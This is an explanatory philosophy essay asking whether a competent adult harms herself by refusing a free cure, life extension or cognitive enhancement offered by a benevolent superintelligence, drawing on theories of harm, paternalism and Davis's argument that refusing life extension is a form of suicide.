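# Is it self-harm to refuse the benefits a superintelligence offers for free?

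## What does it mean to refuse a good that costs nothing?

Moral philosophers and medical ethicists have long asked whether people can harm themselves by refusing something good. For example, a patient might refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, or a man with high blood pressure might not take his pills. Arguments about such cases usually depend on details such as how risky the treatment is, who pays for it and whether the patient understood the doctor. Writers on advanced AI have described a situation in which most of these details no longer matter. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, offers everyone cures, a halt to aging and greater mental powers, and requires nothing in return. A competent adult understands the offer and refuses it.

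The offer is free in a strict sense. It has no price, now or later, and the treatments work without side effects. Supply is unlimited, so her choice doesn't affect anyone else's access. She also has no reason to distrust the giver, which has nothing to sell and does not lie. Most refusals in real hospitals rest on at least one worry about price, effectiveness, side effects, scarcity or trust, and each can be addressed directly. If a patient fears liver damage, for example, her doctor can discuss that risk with her. Without these worries, she can object only to the good itself or to getting it in this way. She may think that a life ought to end at some point, or that a rebuilt memory would no longer be hers.

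### Where the scenario comes from

Transhumanists, who favor using technology to overcome aging and other limits of the human body and mind, have long hoped for such an offer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old and sick to youthful health. He asks when to build such a machine, given that it might kill everyone. In the simplest version of his model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%. The calculation assumes that everyone gets the longer life, but a person who would decline the treatment would face the risk without gaining the extra years.

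In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions turn down the technologies that would improve their decisions, and so fall further and further behind. North (2025), in *RDN on Dario 110125*, quotes the passage where Amodei calls this "the opt-out problem" and compares it to the anti-vaccine movement.

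The best-known version in fiction is the Culture, the interstellar society of Iain M. Banks's novels. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds, the machines that govern the worlds where people live, as having almost infinite scope and power. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that citizens normally live three and a half to four centuries, mostly in bodies like those of people in their mid-twenties, then age and die. They regard death as giving shape to life. Some choose biological immortality, and some stay closer to the original human form for aesthetic or philosophical reasons. Banks writes that nothing is compulsory, though anyone who renounces the Culture altogether loses access to its technology.

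Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what is good for people, also considers this scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* names two problems with help from a much stronger agent. The help may be so powerful that the weaker party's choices no longer affect the outcome, or people may rely on it so completely that they stop using their own strength. Both problems remain when the help is free and safe, so "costs nothing" has to mean that the help has no price and no side effects, though accepting it may still have a downside someone could care about.

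### Three refusals

One woman, three offers. She is 70 and, without any help from the superintelligence, has about 15 years left.

- The cure. She has an infection that will soon kill her and that nobody can catch from her. A painless treatment would clear it and give her back her 15 years. She refuses it.
- The life extension. She is in ordinary health for her age. A treatment would hold her yearly risk of death at 1 in 500 for good, which gives her 500 more years on average. She refuses it.
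- The enhancement. A safe procedure would improve her memory and reasoning well beyond what health requires. She refuses it.

The 500-year figure assumes that her yearly risk of death, *r*, never changes. Her chance of being alive after *n* years is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and her average time until death is 1/*r* years, which is 500 when *r* is 1 in 500. Bostrom uses the same rule with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, to get the figure of roughly 1,400 years. The treatment in the example is therefore modest by the standards of this literature, since it leaves her with nearly three times a young adult's risk.

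The five centuries are an average, and individual outcomes vary widely. Even if she accepted, she would have a 3% chance of dying within the first 15 years. Her chance of living more than 346 years is about even, and her chance of living another thousand is a little better than one in eight. She is therefore turning down a gamble with very good odds, since nobody can promise her the five centuries.

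This report uses three cases because they prompt different intuitions. Refusing the cure looks like a hospital patient letting a treatable illness kill her. Refusing the enhancement looks more like not bothering to learn the piano. Life extension falls between them because it postpones death, as the cure does, but lets a person live far longer than people now consider normal.

### Why abundance changes the comparison

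Before the superintelligence arrives, the 70-year-old in ordinary health has 15 years ahead of her, and nobody thinks she is harming herself. If she declines its offer, she still has 15 years and nothing in her life has got worse, but she now has 485 fewer years than she could have had. If the superintelligence later finds a way to cut the risk to 1 in 5,000, that shortfall grows about tenfold without changing her life.

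The shortfall comes from comparing what a person has with what she would have if she accepted everything on offer, which might be called the abundant baseline. By that measure the refuser has lost most of a possible life, though she is no worse off than she was before. The baseline also makes the loss from refusing one offer depend on which others she would have accepted. The cure alone would give her about 15 more years, but if she would also have accepted the life extension, she loses about 500 years by refusing the cure.

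This standard is so severe that nearly every citizen of Banks's Culture fails it. They die at around 400 although they could choose to live forever, and Banks presents this as ordinary good manners.

Psychiatrists face a related choice of baseline when they ask whether a patient has been pressured into treatment. George Szmukler's chapter *Treatment pressures and 'coercion'* (2017) distinguishes an offer from a threat by whether a patient who refuses ends up worse off than a "moral baseline", roughly where she ought to stand in any case. Setting that baseline requires a judgment about what people are owed. The abundant baseline only describes what is available, so drawing a moral conclusion from it requires a separate moral premise.

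### Four questions

"She would be 485 years better off, so she is harming herself, so she is doing something wrong, so someone should stop her." People do talk this way, and it takes three inferences at a run. There are four questions in that sentence:

1. Is she worse off than she would have been?
2. Has she been harmed?
3. Has she done wrong?
4. May anyone interfere?

Whether refusing a benefit leaves someone worse off than she could have been, whether it harms her, whether it is immoral, and whether others may stop her are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. A keen chess player who turns down free coaching will be a weaker player than she could have been, but few people would call her harmed. Whether they are right depends on which theory of harm is correct. On most views, a man who smokes alone at home harms himself, but many people who agree see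 nothing immoral in it. Others think he does wrong but would still be appalled if the neighbors took his cigarettes.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds it very implausible that a benefit to someone could by itself settle whether others may impose it. He says any sensible view has to distinguish doing good for someone at her request from forcing it on her. He adds that if having others respect her decisions is itself part of a person's good, counting the years of life a forced treatment adds can't settle whether it leaves her better off. The answer to the fourth question therefore affects the answer to the first.

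### What counts as self-harm

Clinicians define self-harm narrowly. NICE, England's health guidance body, defines it in *Terms used in this guideline* as intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever the apparent purpose of the act. Its earlier guideline, *Self-harm* (2011), excludes damage from heavy drinking or recreational drugs, starvation in anorexia nervosa, and accidents. The woman neither poisons nor injures herself, and none of the three refusals comes close to meeting this definition.

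In the philosophical question, "self-harm" has a wider sense and means any harm that people do to their own interests. Heavy drinking can count, and perhaps refusing a cure can too, if failing to take a benefit can be a harm at all. Calling a refusal "self-harm" in this sense doesn't imply illness or distress, but the word's clinical meaning can easily make the refusal sound alarming without the evidence that would justify alarm.

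A self-regarding choice is one whose important effects fall on the chooser, or on others only with their consent. The three cases come close to that. Her infection can't spread, and with unlimited supply she uses up no nurse's time. Amodei's comparison with the anti-vaccine movement fits badly here, because people who refuse vaccines can infect their neighbors. Her family may still grieve, though. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, points out that almost any part of a person's life has some effect on people who never agreed to it, and calls the task of marking off a protected area "largely an unsolved puzzle". The definition therefore depends heavily on which effects count as important, and nobody has a precise test for that.

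### Paternalism and the ways of changing her mind

According to the Stanford entry on paternalism, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because the one interfering believes it will promote the person's welfare, interests or values. Grill notes that some definitions add a fourth condition, that the paternalist feels superior to the other person. Between humans, that attitude is often the insulting part. A superintelligence would be correct that it knows more about medicine than the person it offers to help, but that would not settle whether it knows more about how that person should live.

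The standard illustration of soft and hard paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and bystanders can't warn him because they share no language with him. Soft paternalism is the view that interfering for a person's own good is justified only if the person's choice is not informed and voluntary. A soft paternalist will grab the man to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let go if he does, even if he means to die. Hard paternalism is the view that interfering can be justified even when the choice is informed and voluntary, so a hard paternalist may sometimes keep hold of him.

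Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If the 70-year-old refuses life extension because she wrongly expects five centuries of frailty, what Dworkin calls a weak paternalist could intervene to serve her own goals. If she refuses because she thinks 85 years make a complete life, only a strong paternalist, who is willing to correct people's values, has grounds to intervene.

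Interference also comes in degrees. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranks public health policies on a ladder that runs from doing nothing to eliminating choice. The higher the rung, the stronger the justification it needs, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling* explains. For individual patients, Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, sets out a scale from informing to coercing. Put together and applied to life extension, the steps look like this:

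| Step | What the superintelligence does |
|---|---|
| Information | Gives her the survival figures and stops there |
| Recommendation | Adds that it thinks she should accept |
| Persuasion | Goes on arguing in the hope that she will agree |
| Nudge | Enrolls every 70-year-old automatically, with an easy way to opt out |
| Incentives and penalties | Makes accepting more rewarding, or refusing more costly |
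| Override | Treats her although she has refused |

The order is rough because writers define both nudges and persuasion differently. A nudge usually means a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any option or changing costs much. The Stanford entry reports that Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce the idea, now also counts reminders and plain information as nudges. Fleisje distinguishes convincing patients, who come to want the treatment, from persuading patients, who give in but still prefer something else. One Norwegian patient in Fleisje's study dreaded the needle for a spinal block and kept asking for a general anesthetic, but hesitantly consented to the block after the doctor argued for it at length. Most writers would call both convincing and persuading "persuasion" and consider neither paternalistic, but Fleisje thinks this doctor did act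 paternalistically.

Override is easier to recognize. *Compulsion and “coercion” in mental health care* (Szmukler, 2015) describes compulsion as forcing a person to accept treatment they have refused. Override includes compulsion and quieter methods, such as treating a person while they sleep. The Nuffield ladder's example of eliminating choice is forcibly isolating patients with infectious diseases, which protects other people. The Council's accompanying principles rule out coercing adults to lead healthy lives.

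*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield scheme treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, when some increase it. Of the three offers, this objection is strongest for the enhancement, because the woman is refusing a better ability to weigh offers like this one.

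## Does refusing a benefit harm the person who refuses it?

The 70-year-old who turns down life extension gives up 485 expected years. Whether she harms herself depends on what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The most widely held theory of harm is the counterfactual account, which says that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. If 500 more years would be better for her than 15, refusing life extension harms her by depriving her of 485 years. Refusing the cure deprives her of about 15 years. Refusing the enhancement harms her by however much a better memory would have improved her life, which is harder to measure.

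These verdicts concern overall harm. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) gives the example of a rescuer who breaks your leg while saving your life, which does you some harm but benefits you on balance. Five extra centuries would probably contain some misery too, but only the balance matters here.

The account is simple, and it can explain why an early death is a harm, because the person would otherwise have had more good life. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) attack the account in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, but even they think no other available account can explain harms of this kind. Anyone who wants to call the refusal self-harm will probably start with this account.

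### Batman's golf clubs

The standard objection to the counterfactual account is that it counts merely failing to benefit someone as harming them. In a case by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because Batman only failed to benefit Robin. Philosophers call this the failure-to-benefit problem. It bears directly on someone who refuses a benefit, because she both withholds the benefit and goes without it.

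Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the verdict. The Joker surely harms Robin, at least a little, by stopping him from getting the clubs. But he does this only by changing Batman's mind, and the change of mind has the same effect on Robin as the Joker's meddling, so if the meddling harms Robin, the change of mind does too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to be quicker to call an act harmful when they think it wrong or ill-meant. For those who still can't accept that missing out on golf clubs is a harm, Hanna suggests requiring a loss of some minimum size. The refuser's loss of 485 years would still count as a harm, since any threshold low enough to be useful would be far below that.

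Hanna also separates how large a harm is from how much it matters morally. If Batman decides against giving Robin a fortune, the harm is large because Robin misses out on a lot, but Batman may have had no strong reason to give it. Likewise, a person who refuses a benefit could lose an enormous number of years without this giving her, or anyone else, a decisive reason to do anything about it.

In *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), Feit also counts these cases as real harms, calling them preventive, and argues that the account is compatible with many views about how much harm matters. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) disputes that defense. The dispute matters because anyone who counts every withheld gift as a harm has to explain why "do no harm" still sounds like a serious rule.

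In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Justin Klocksiem separates whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. On his view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't inflict it, because Batman was passive and broke no obligation. By the same reasoning, the refuser would lose 485 years without harming herself.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, reply that whether Batman harms Robin can't be separated so easily from whether his decision does. If Batman's decision is a harm to Robin, then Batman harms Robin in making it, just as anyone who performs a kick kicks and anyone who gives an insult insults. They also doubt that blaming Batman was ever the critics' only or main complaint. Critics typically find it implausible that his decision harms Robin, and Klocksiem doesn't remove that implication.

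This seems right, and it is more obvious when the person who acts is also the person affected. "Her refusal was a terrible harm to her, but she did herself no harm" is hard to make sense of.

### What if she had not refused?

The counterfactual account doesn't imply that every missed benefit is a harm. In Klocksiem's example, Clark has a $50 bill in his pocket, wonders for no particular reason whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides not to. Jimmy would have been better off with the money. But if Clark hadn't made that decision, he might have kept dithering or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would still have had nothing. In that case, the decision made no difference to Jimmy, so it didn't harm him. Batman's case is different because he had already meant to give the clubs away.

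Whether the refuser can avoid the charge of self-harm in the same way depends on how the superintelligence runs its program. If it treats every 70-year-old who doesn't object, she would have had 500 years had she not refused. But if it treats only those who say yes, then without this particular refusal she might have left the message unanswered or refused later, and in either case she would still have had 15 years. So the same refusal, made for the same reasons and followed by the same life, harms her by 485 years under the first procedure and not at all under the second.

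Her character makes an equally strange difference. If the treatment requires her consent, a woman who nearly accepted harms herself a great deal by refusing, because she could easily have said yes, while a woman who has been firmly against it for decades hardly harms herself at all. This may be partly right, since the waverer came closer to gaining the extra centuries of life, but it's a peculiar reason to say that only she suffered a catastrophe.

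The offer also stays open, so if she refuses on Monday she can accept on Tuesday and lose little by waiting. Suppose her chance of dying untreated in the coming year is 2%. A day's delay then carries a 0.02/365 chance of losing 500 years, an expected loss of ten days. She lives one day in the meantime, so Monday's refusal loses her about nine days of expected life if she accepts on Tuesday. She loses 485 years by never accepting, and that loss need not come from any single refusal.

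But never accepting isn't an event in the way that a decision is. To say that *her not getting the treatment* harms her, we would have to count it as an event, and Carlson and colleagues warn against letting in "negative" events like this. If Jimmy's not receiving $50 is an event that harms him, then so is his not receiving $1,000, and he suffers that harm even on a day when Clark gives him the $50. Similarly, a woman who accepts the 500 years would be harmed by not receiving 501.

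The counterfactual account can also have the opposite problem of leaving out a harm that seems real. If the refuser has signed a standing instruction to decline on her behalf whenever she fails to answer, her own refusal of the cure makes no difference, so on this account it is harmless, although she dies of the infection. This has the same structure as Bradley's case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. Philosophers call it preemption because one cause takes effect before another can.

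A natural response to both problems is to restrict the alternatives that count. For free acts, Hanna proposes comparing what happened with the closest situation in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type, where her intentions fix the type. This excludes next Tuesday's refusal, because it is an act of the same type. Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, restricts the comparison to alternatives that bear on the practical question a person faces. The refuser's question is presumably whether to have the treatment, so the natural comparison is with accepting it, and the 485 years count again. But the result now depends on a rule about which alternatives are relevant, and we can't get that rule just by asking what would have happened.

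### Worse than before, or simply badly off

Other theories define harm without comparing what happened to what would have happened otherwise. Unruh (2022) compares several of these theories in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* and distinguishes suffering a harm, which is a state a person is in, from harming, which is bringing that state about.

On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before. The morning after refusing life extension, the woman is as well off as she was the day before, so she has suffered no harm yet. Over the next 15 years, though, her knees and eyesight will get worse, and on this account each decline is a harm. It doesn't follow that her refusal harms her. Unruh describes a dying patient whose doctor gives her a drug that can only slow her deterioration. The patient is worse off after the drug than before it, so she suffers harm,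 but the doctor doesn't harm her. A defender of the refuser can similarly say that aging causes her decline and her refusal only allows it to continue.

Even if one blames the refusal for the whole decline, the loss is much smaller than the loss of 485 years of life. Unruh offers a rough measure of severity, the amount of well-being lost multiplied by how long the loss lasts, and admits that it is too simple. Suppose the woman's well-being is 100. With treatment, it would stay there for 500 years. Without treatment, it falls steadily to 40 over 15 years, and then she dies. Her well-being is 30 lower on average for 15 years, a loss of 450. The counterfactual account compares 500 years at 100 with 15 years at an average of 70, a difference of 48,950. That is more than a hundred times as much, and nearly all of it is well-being from the 485 years she never had.

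The temporal account fails to count a painful condition present from birth as a harm, because the child has never been better off. Noncomparative accounts avoid this problem by defining harm as being badly off, regardless of how the person was before or might have been. In the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's version, harm is a conflict between a person's will and her life or circumstances. A considered refusal produces a life that fits the refuser's will, so it is hard to see how it could harm her, and treating her against her will would be more likely to do so.

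Elizabeth Harman's noncomparative view gives a different result because it counts disease, disability and death as harms in themselves. On this view, refusing the cure leaves the woman with two harms, a disease and a death, whether or not she wanted them. But everyone in these examples dies eventually, including the woman who accepts and lives to 570, so counting death as a harm doesn't by itself explain why dying at 85 is worse than dying at 570.

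Noncomparative views don't easily account for harm to people who lose something but are still doing well. In one of Unruh's cases, a brilliant professor takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points, and she seems to suffer harm although she remains very clever. Unruh therefore proposes a hybrid account, on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off or has less well-being than before.

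Two of Unruh's examples are close to the three offers. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, Bob suffers harm, but if she stops a van bringing his Christmas present, he only fails to get a benefit. For the woman, refusing the cure is like stopping her own ambulance, and refusing the enhancement is like stopping the delivery of her own present. Refusing life extension is like doing both, since life extension would spare her the ailments of old age and also give her centuries of life that nobody has had before.

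Death is a problem for the temporal and hybrid accounts. A dead person has no level of well-being, so she can't be badly off or worse off than before. Critics object that, on these accounts, even a murder victim isn't harmed by dying. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024), Unruh gives three possible replies. One is to concede that death isn't a harm but say that it prevents benefits, which is bad enough. Another, following Harman, is to count death as a noncomparative harm. The third is to count a person's prospects as part of how well off she is now, so that a flourishing life about to end is already worse than one that will continue.

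The appeal to prospects could change the verdict on life extension. If chances count as present well-being, the superintelligence's offer may have made the woman better off as soon as it arrived, by opening up 500 years to her. Refusing would then reduce her prospects from 500 years to 15, a huge harm even on the temporal account. But if she was never going to accept, it isn't clear that her prospects ever improved. And since the offer stays open, she can't lose it just by saying no.

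Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a causal version of the comparison with the past, on which harming someone just is making her worse off than she used to be. On this view, whether refusing a remedy harms a person depends on whether the refusal causes the decline that the remedy would have stopped. Zhou takes no side on the correct theory of causation and relies on common sense. By that standard, a gardener who promised to water the plants and didn't tends to count as causing their decline, but it is less clear whether a woman who declines to stop aging causes hers.

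The verdicts in the table's temporal and hybrid rows describe what she suffers after refusing, but leave open whether the refusal caused it.

| Account | Refusing the cure | Refusing life extension | Refusing the enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, compared with accepting | Harm of about 15 years | Harm of about 485 years | Harm, if she would have lived better |
| Temporal | She suffers harm as she sickens | She suffers harm as she ages | No harm |
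| Noncomparative, Shiffrin's version | No harm, if the outcome fits her will | No harm, on the same condition | No harm |
| Hybrid | She suffers harm because she is ill | She suffers harm as she ages | No harm |
| Causal, compared with before | Harm, if refusing a remedy causes the decline | Harm, on the same condition | No harm |

Refusing the enhancement can be a harm only on the counterfactual account, and whether it is one depends on what makes a life go well. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the account is less neutral on that question than its supporters claim. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure would need to know whether a better memory would have made the woman happier, while someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself could call the refusal a harm without knowing that.

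### 400 years when 500 are on offer

Suppose a second woman accepts a treatment that gives her 400 years when one that gives 500 is also available. Most people would say she had done rather well. But if she would otherwise have taken the 500, the counterfactual account implies that she harmed herself by forgoing 100 years. Carlson and colleagues describe a parallel case in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better set. The account implies that Batman harms Robin by giving him the good clubs.

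The counterfactual account compares an action only with what would have happened otherwise. Carlson considers a stricter version, the Maximizing Account, on which an action harms someone whenever any available alternative would have left them better off. This removes the puzzle about dithering, because it no longer matters what she would have done instead. It also turns the abundant baseline into a theory of harm. But it implies that someone who gives a stranger $1,000 out of kindness harms the stranger if they could have given $2,000. With a superintelligence that keeps improving its treatments, almost everyone would, on this account, be harming themselves almost all the time.

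Carlson adds that using the best option as the dividing line looks arbitrary. One could instead say that only the worst option harms and all the others benefit. If the choices are giving a stranger nothing, $1,000 or $2,000, at most the first seems harmful. With lives of 15, 400 and 500 years on offer, this rule would mean that the person who refused and got 15 years harmed herself, while the woman who took 400 did not. But if a worse option were added, such as ten years, the rule would no longer count the refusal as harmful, which can't be right either.

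### Who sets the default?

Some computer scientists who want machines to avoid causing harm have made the baseline an explicit input. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action against a default action that the user of the formula has to specify. In simplified form:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

*U* is how good an outcome is for the person, and *E* averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Because the formula takes the maximum with zero, only cases in which the default would have turned out better add to the harm. A matching formula gives the benefit, and benefit minus harm always equals the expected value of the action minus that of the default.

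Their medical example shows why it helps to distinguish the two. A certain disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, the first drug does no harm, because it kills nobody. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

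Suppose *U* is the number of years the refuser lives from now, and that she would live exactly 15 years untreated. If the default is acceptance, her refusal has an expected harm of about 485.2 years and an expected benefit of about 0.2 years. The benefit comes from the few cases in which she would have died within 15 years even if she had accepted. If the default is refusal, both figures are zero, because the formula compares her refusal with itself. Refusing the cure also counts as harmless under this default, so "whatever happens if she does nothing" is a poor default for anyone who thinks people can harm themselves by neglect.

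*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than the outcome of some alternative. Robin has no particular reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and Batman doesn't harm him by not giving him any. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, his default is plausibly to get them, and not getting them harms him. The paper applies the same reasoning to tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, but not in much of Europe.

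If the default is an ordinary human life, with ordinary faculties, ending at about 85, the answers for the three offers are rather attractive. The woman who refuses the cure harms herself, because she dies at 70, below the default. The woman who refuses life extension reaches the default, so she doesn't harm herself. Neither does the woman who refuses the enhancement, since she still has ordinary memory, or the woman who took 400 years instead of 500, since she is far above the default.

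Measuring harm against an ordinary life doesn't hold up well, however. A 90-year-old who refuses a painless cure would not count as harming herself, because she has already passed 85. What counts as ordinary also changes. Once most people have accepted life extension, an ordinary life might last 500 years, and a refusal that was harmless in the first decade of the offer would become a grave self-harm without any change in what the refuser did or got. Citizens of Banks's Culture who die at around 400 would not count as harming themselves, because dying at that age is customary there.

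Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and regard the room this leaves for disagreement as a strength. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending their life may, on this view, be disagreeing about the default. Promises and customs can often settle the default between two people, but they help much less with a person's choices about herself. A promise or custom can entitle Robin to expect golf clubs from Batman, but it's odd to say that the refuser is entitled to expect herself to accept.

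Her own settled plans may be a better guide. If she had long meant to accept and then panicked at the clinic, her refusal leaves her with less than she was counting on, much as Batman's change of mind leaves Robin. If she has thought for 30 years that 85 is a good age to stop, her refusal takes away nothing she was counting on. But by this standard, someone who firmly plans to die of a curable infection doesn't harm herself either, which many people will find hard to accept.

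### Reasons, and whether to keep the word

Harm is supposed to be something a person has reason to avoid. Carlson argues that the counterfactual account breaks this link, using a game of darts in which hitting one board wins $1,000 and hitting another wins $100. If you hit the first board, your dart would otherwise have landed in a thin ring around it worth $1,200. If you hit the second, you would otherwise have missed and won nothing. The account implies that winning $1,000 harms you and winning $100 benefits you, yet you have no reason to prefer the $100.

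The same thing can happen with years of life. Suppose the superintelligence offers packages of 500, 400 and 20 years. A woman who takes 400 but would otherwise have taken 500 harms herself, whereas one who takes 20 but would otherwise have refused them all and had 15 benefits herself. Someone choosing between the 400-year and 20-year packages to live longer should therefore ignore which one is the "harm".

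One response is that something is harmful only in comparison with a stated alternative. Refusing harms the woman compared with accepting, but benefits her compared with taking poison. This is hard to dispute, but Carlson reports Bradley's objection that almost every action would then be harmful compared with one alternative and beneficial compared with another, so a rule against harming would be impossible to obey. The philosopher Alastair Norcross draws the more radical conclusion that, strictly speaking, no acts really harm. Eggleston (2025) disputes this in *Some Acts Really Harm*.

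In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, Bradley calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with better-behaved concepts. The refuser's case makes this tempting, because we can say without using the word that she expects 485 fewer years than she could have had, that she is no worse off than yesterday, and that she will grow frail when she needn't have. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether it is harm may not be asking about anything further. *Harm as negative prudential value* rejects the proposal and defends a noncomparative definition instead. Law and medicine also rely on the word too heavily to drop it soon.

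The most recent objection, from Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), is that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that the victim would not have been. If he is right, the counterfactual account fails in everyday cases as well as in the Batman example.

Pitcovski and Peet had raised a related worry. They imagine Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to drive. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to kidnapping and slavery, but she dies before she gets there. There seems to be no fact about which way the coin would have landed, and so no fact about whether death harmed her. They can accept that result for Ruth, but they are more concerned that, if physics is chancy, almost every life has some remote continuation that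 goes horribly wrong. It would then hardly ever be definitely true that someone would have been better off if they had lived.

A 500-year life has far more points at which events could go differently than Ruth's drive. Even a superintelligence might be unable to say how this particular woman's fourth century would have gone, because there might be no fact to know. Hanna, who has some sympathy for such doubts about what people would freely have done, suggests saying that an act *probably* harms. We can say at least that about her refusal, since accepting would give her about a 97% chance of living longer than the 15 years she would otherwise expect, and she can know this before she answers.

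## Is refusing life extension a form of suicide?

A woman who refuses life extension knows she will almost certainly die centuries sooner than she needed to. John K. Davis, a philosopher who favors developing such treatments, concludes that her refusal is a kind of suicide. He raised the issue in *Four Ways Life Extension will Change Our Relationship with Death* (2016) and again in his book *New Methuselahs* (2018).

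Davis sorts people in a world with life extension into three groups, as Nicholas Agar explains in a review of *New Methuselahs*. The Haves can get the treatment and take it, the Have-nots can't get it, and the Will-nots could have it but turn it down. If a superintelligence treats everyone for free, there are no Have-nots, and anyone who goes on aging does so by choice. Filled out a little from Agar's summary, the argument about the Will-nots runs as follows:

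1. Deliberately disconnecting yourself from a life-support machine is a form of suicide.
2. Turning down proven life extension resembles disconnecting yourself in the ways that matter. In both cases a treatment that works is available, and you choose to go without it although you will die sooner.
3. So turning down proven life extension is a form of suicide.

Davis addresses this argument to people who already accept the first step. He allows that suicide need not be immoral, so he isn't condemning anyone. But he recognizes that some Will-nots think suicide is wrong, and they would have to choose between a longer life they don't want and an act they disapprove of.

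Agar finds it odd that Davis tries to persuade people reluctant to extend their lives mainly by telling them that they are choosing a kind of suicide. Davis could instead have described what they would gain from the extra centuries, as Bostrom does.

### Aging as a rising risk

Agar's main objection is that aging makes death more likely each year but doesn't set a date for it. Agar imagines a person with impossibly good luck, whose cells all happen to divide perfectly and who therefore never ages. Davis, by contrast, calls death "a hard limit" that people now meet after about a century. If aging did carry everyone toward a fixed date, refusing the only means of moving that date would look a lot like choosing to die on it.

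The pattern is known as the Gompertz function, after the 19th-century British mathematician and actuary Benjamin Gompertz. Leaving aside car crashes and other external causes, the yearly risk of death grows exponentially beyond a certain age. In the version Davis cites, it doubles every 7 to 10 years after the age of 30, depending on the country. If *r* is a person's yearly risk now and *d* is the number of years it takes to double, then:

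risk after *t* years = *r* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose the 70-year-old in ordinary health has a 2% risk of dying in the coming year, and her risk doubles every 7 years, to 4% at 77, 8% at 84 and 16% at 91. She would live about 15 more years on average, as in the original example. The treatment would hold her risk at 0.2% a year.

| Age | Chance of reaching it if she refuses | Chance of reaching it if she accepts |
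|---|---|---|
| 71 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 85 | 50% | 97% |
| 90 | 28% | 96% |
| 100 | 2% | 94% |
| 110 | Less than 0.01% | 92% |

Davis grants that people who neglect their health, and can foresee that this will shorten their lives, usually don't count as suicides, because they typically aren't doing it *in order to* shorten their lives. They may just enjoy eating and smoking. Agar thinks we can see refusing life extension the same way. If it isn't suicide to live unhealthily when you could live healthily, it isn't suicide to prefer a normal lifespan to a radically longer one.

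This is convincing over a single year but harder to accept over 30. Going without the treatment for a year adds 1.8 percentage points to the woman's risk of dying, and a heavy smoker of her age may well run a bigger extra risk. But over 30 years, her chance of being dead by 100 is about 98% if she refuses and 6% if she accepts, a much larger difference than smoking makes.

A small chance of survival also doesn't distinguish the woman from someone who disconnects a machine. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of living without his ventilator. Anyone who thinks disconnecting it is suicide is unlikely to change their mind because of that chance. So Agar needs more than the absence of a fixed limit on lifespan. For the same reason, whether such a limit exists hardly matters here. Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025), in *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, note that people still disagree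 about whether 122, the age reached by the oldest verified person, is roughly the natural maximum, but the woman's chance of getting close to that age is negligible either way.

Agar's better argument is about what a person hopes for. He imagines a climber close to the summit of Everest who learns that going on will very probably be fatal. The climber goes on anyway, because reaching the top matters more than anything else and there will be no second chance. This may be reckless, but it isn't suicidal. However bad the odds are, the climber hopes to survive and would not see survival as a failure, as someone who earnestly wants to die would.

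We can ask the same thing about the 70-year-old. Suppose she refuses the treatment and then turns out to be Agar's impossibly lucky person, still in good health at 150. She will probably be delighted if she refused because she didn't want a machine rebuilding her body, but her plan will have failed if she refused because she thinks a life should end at about 85.

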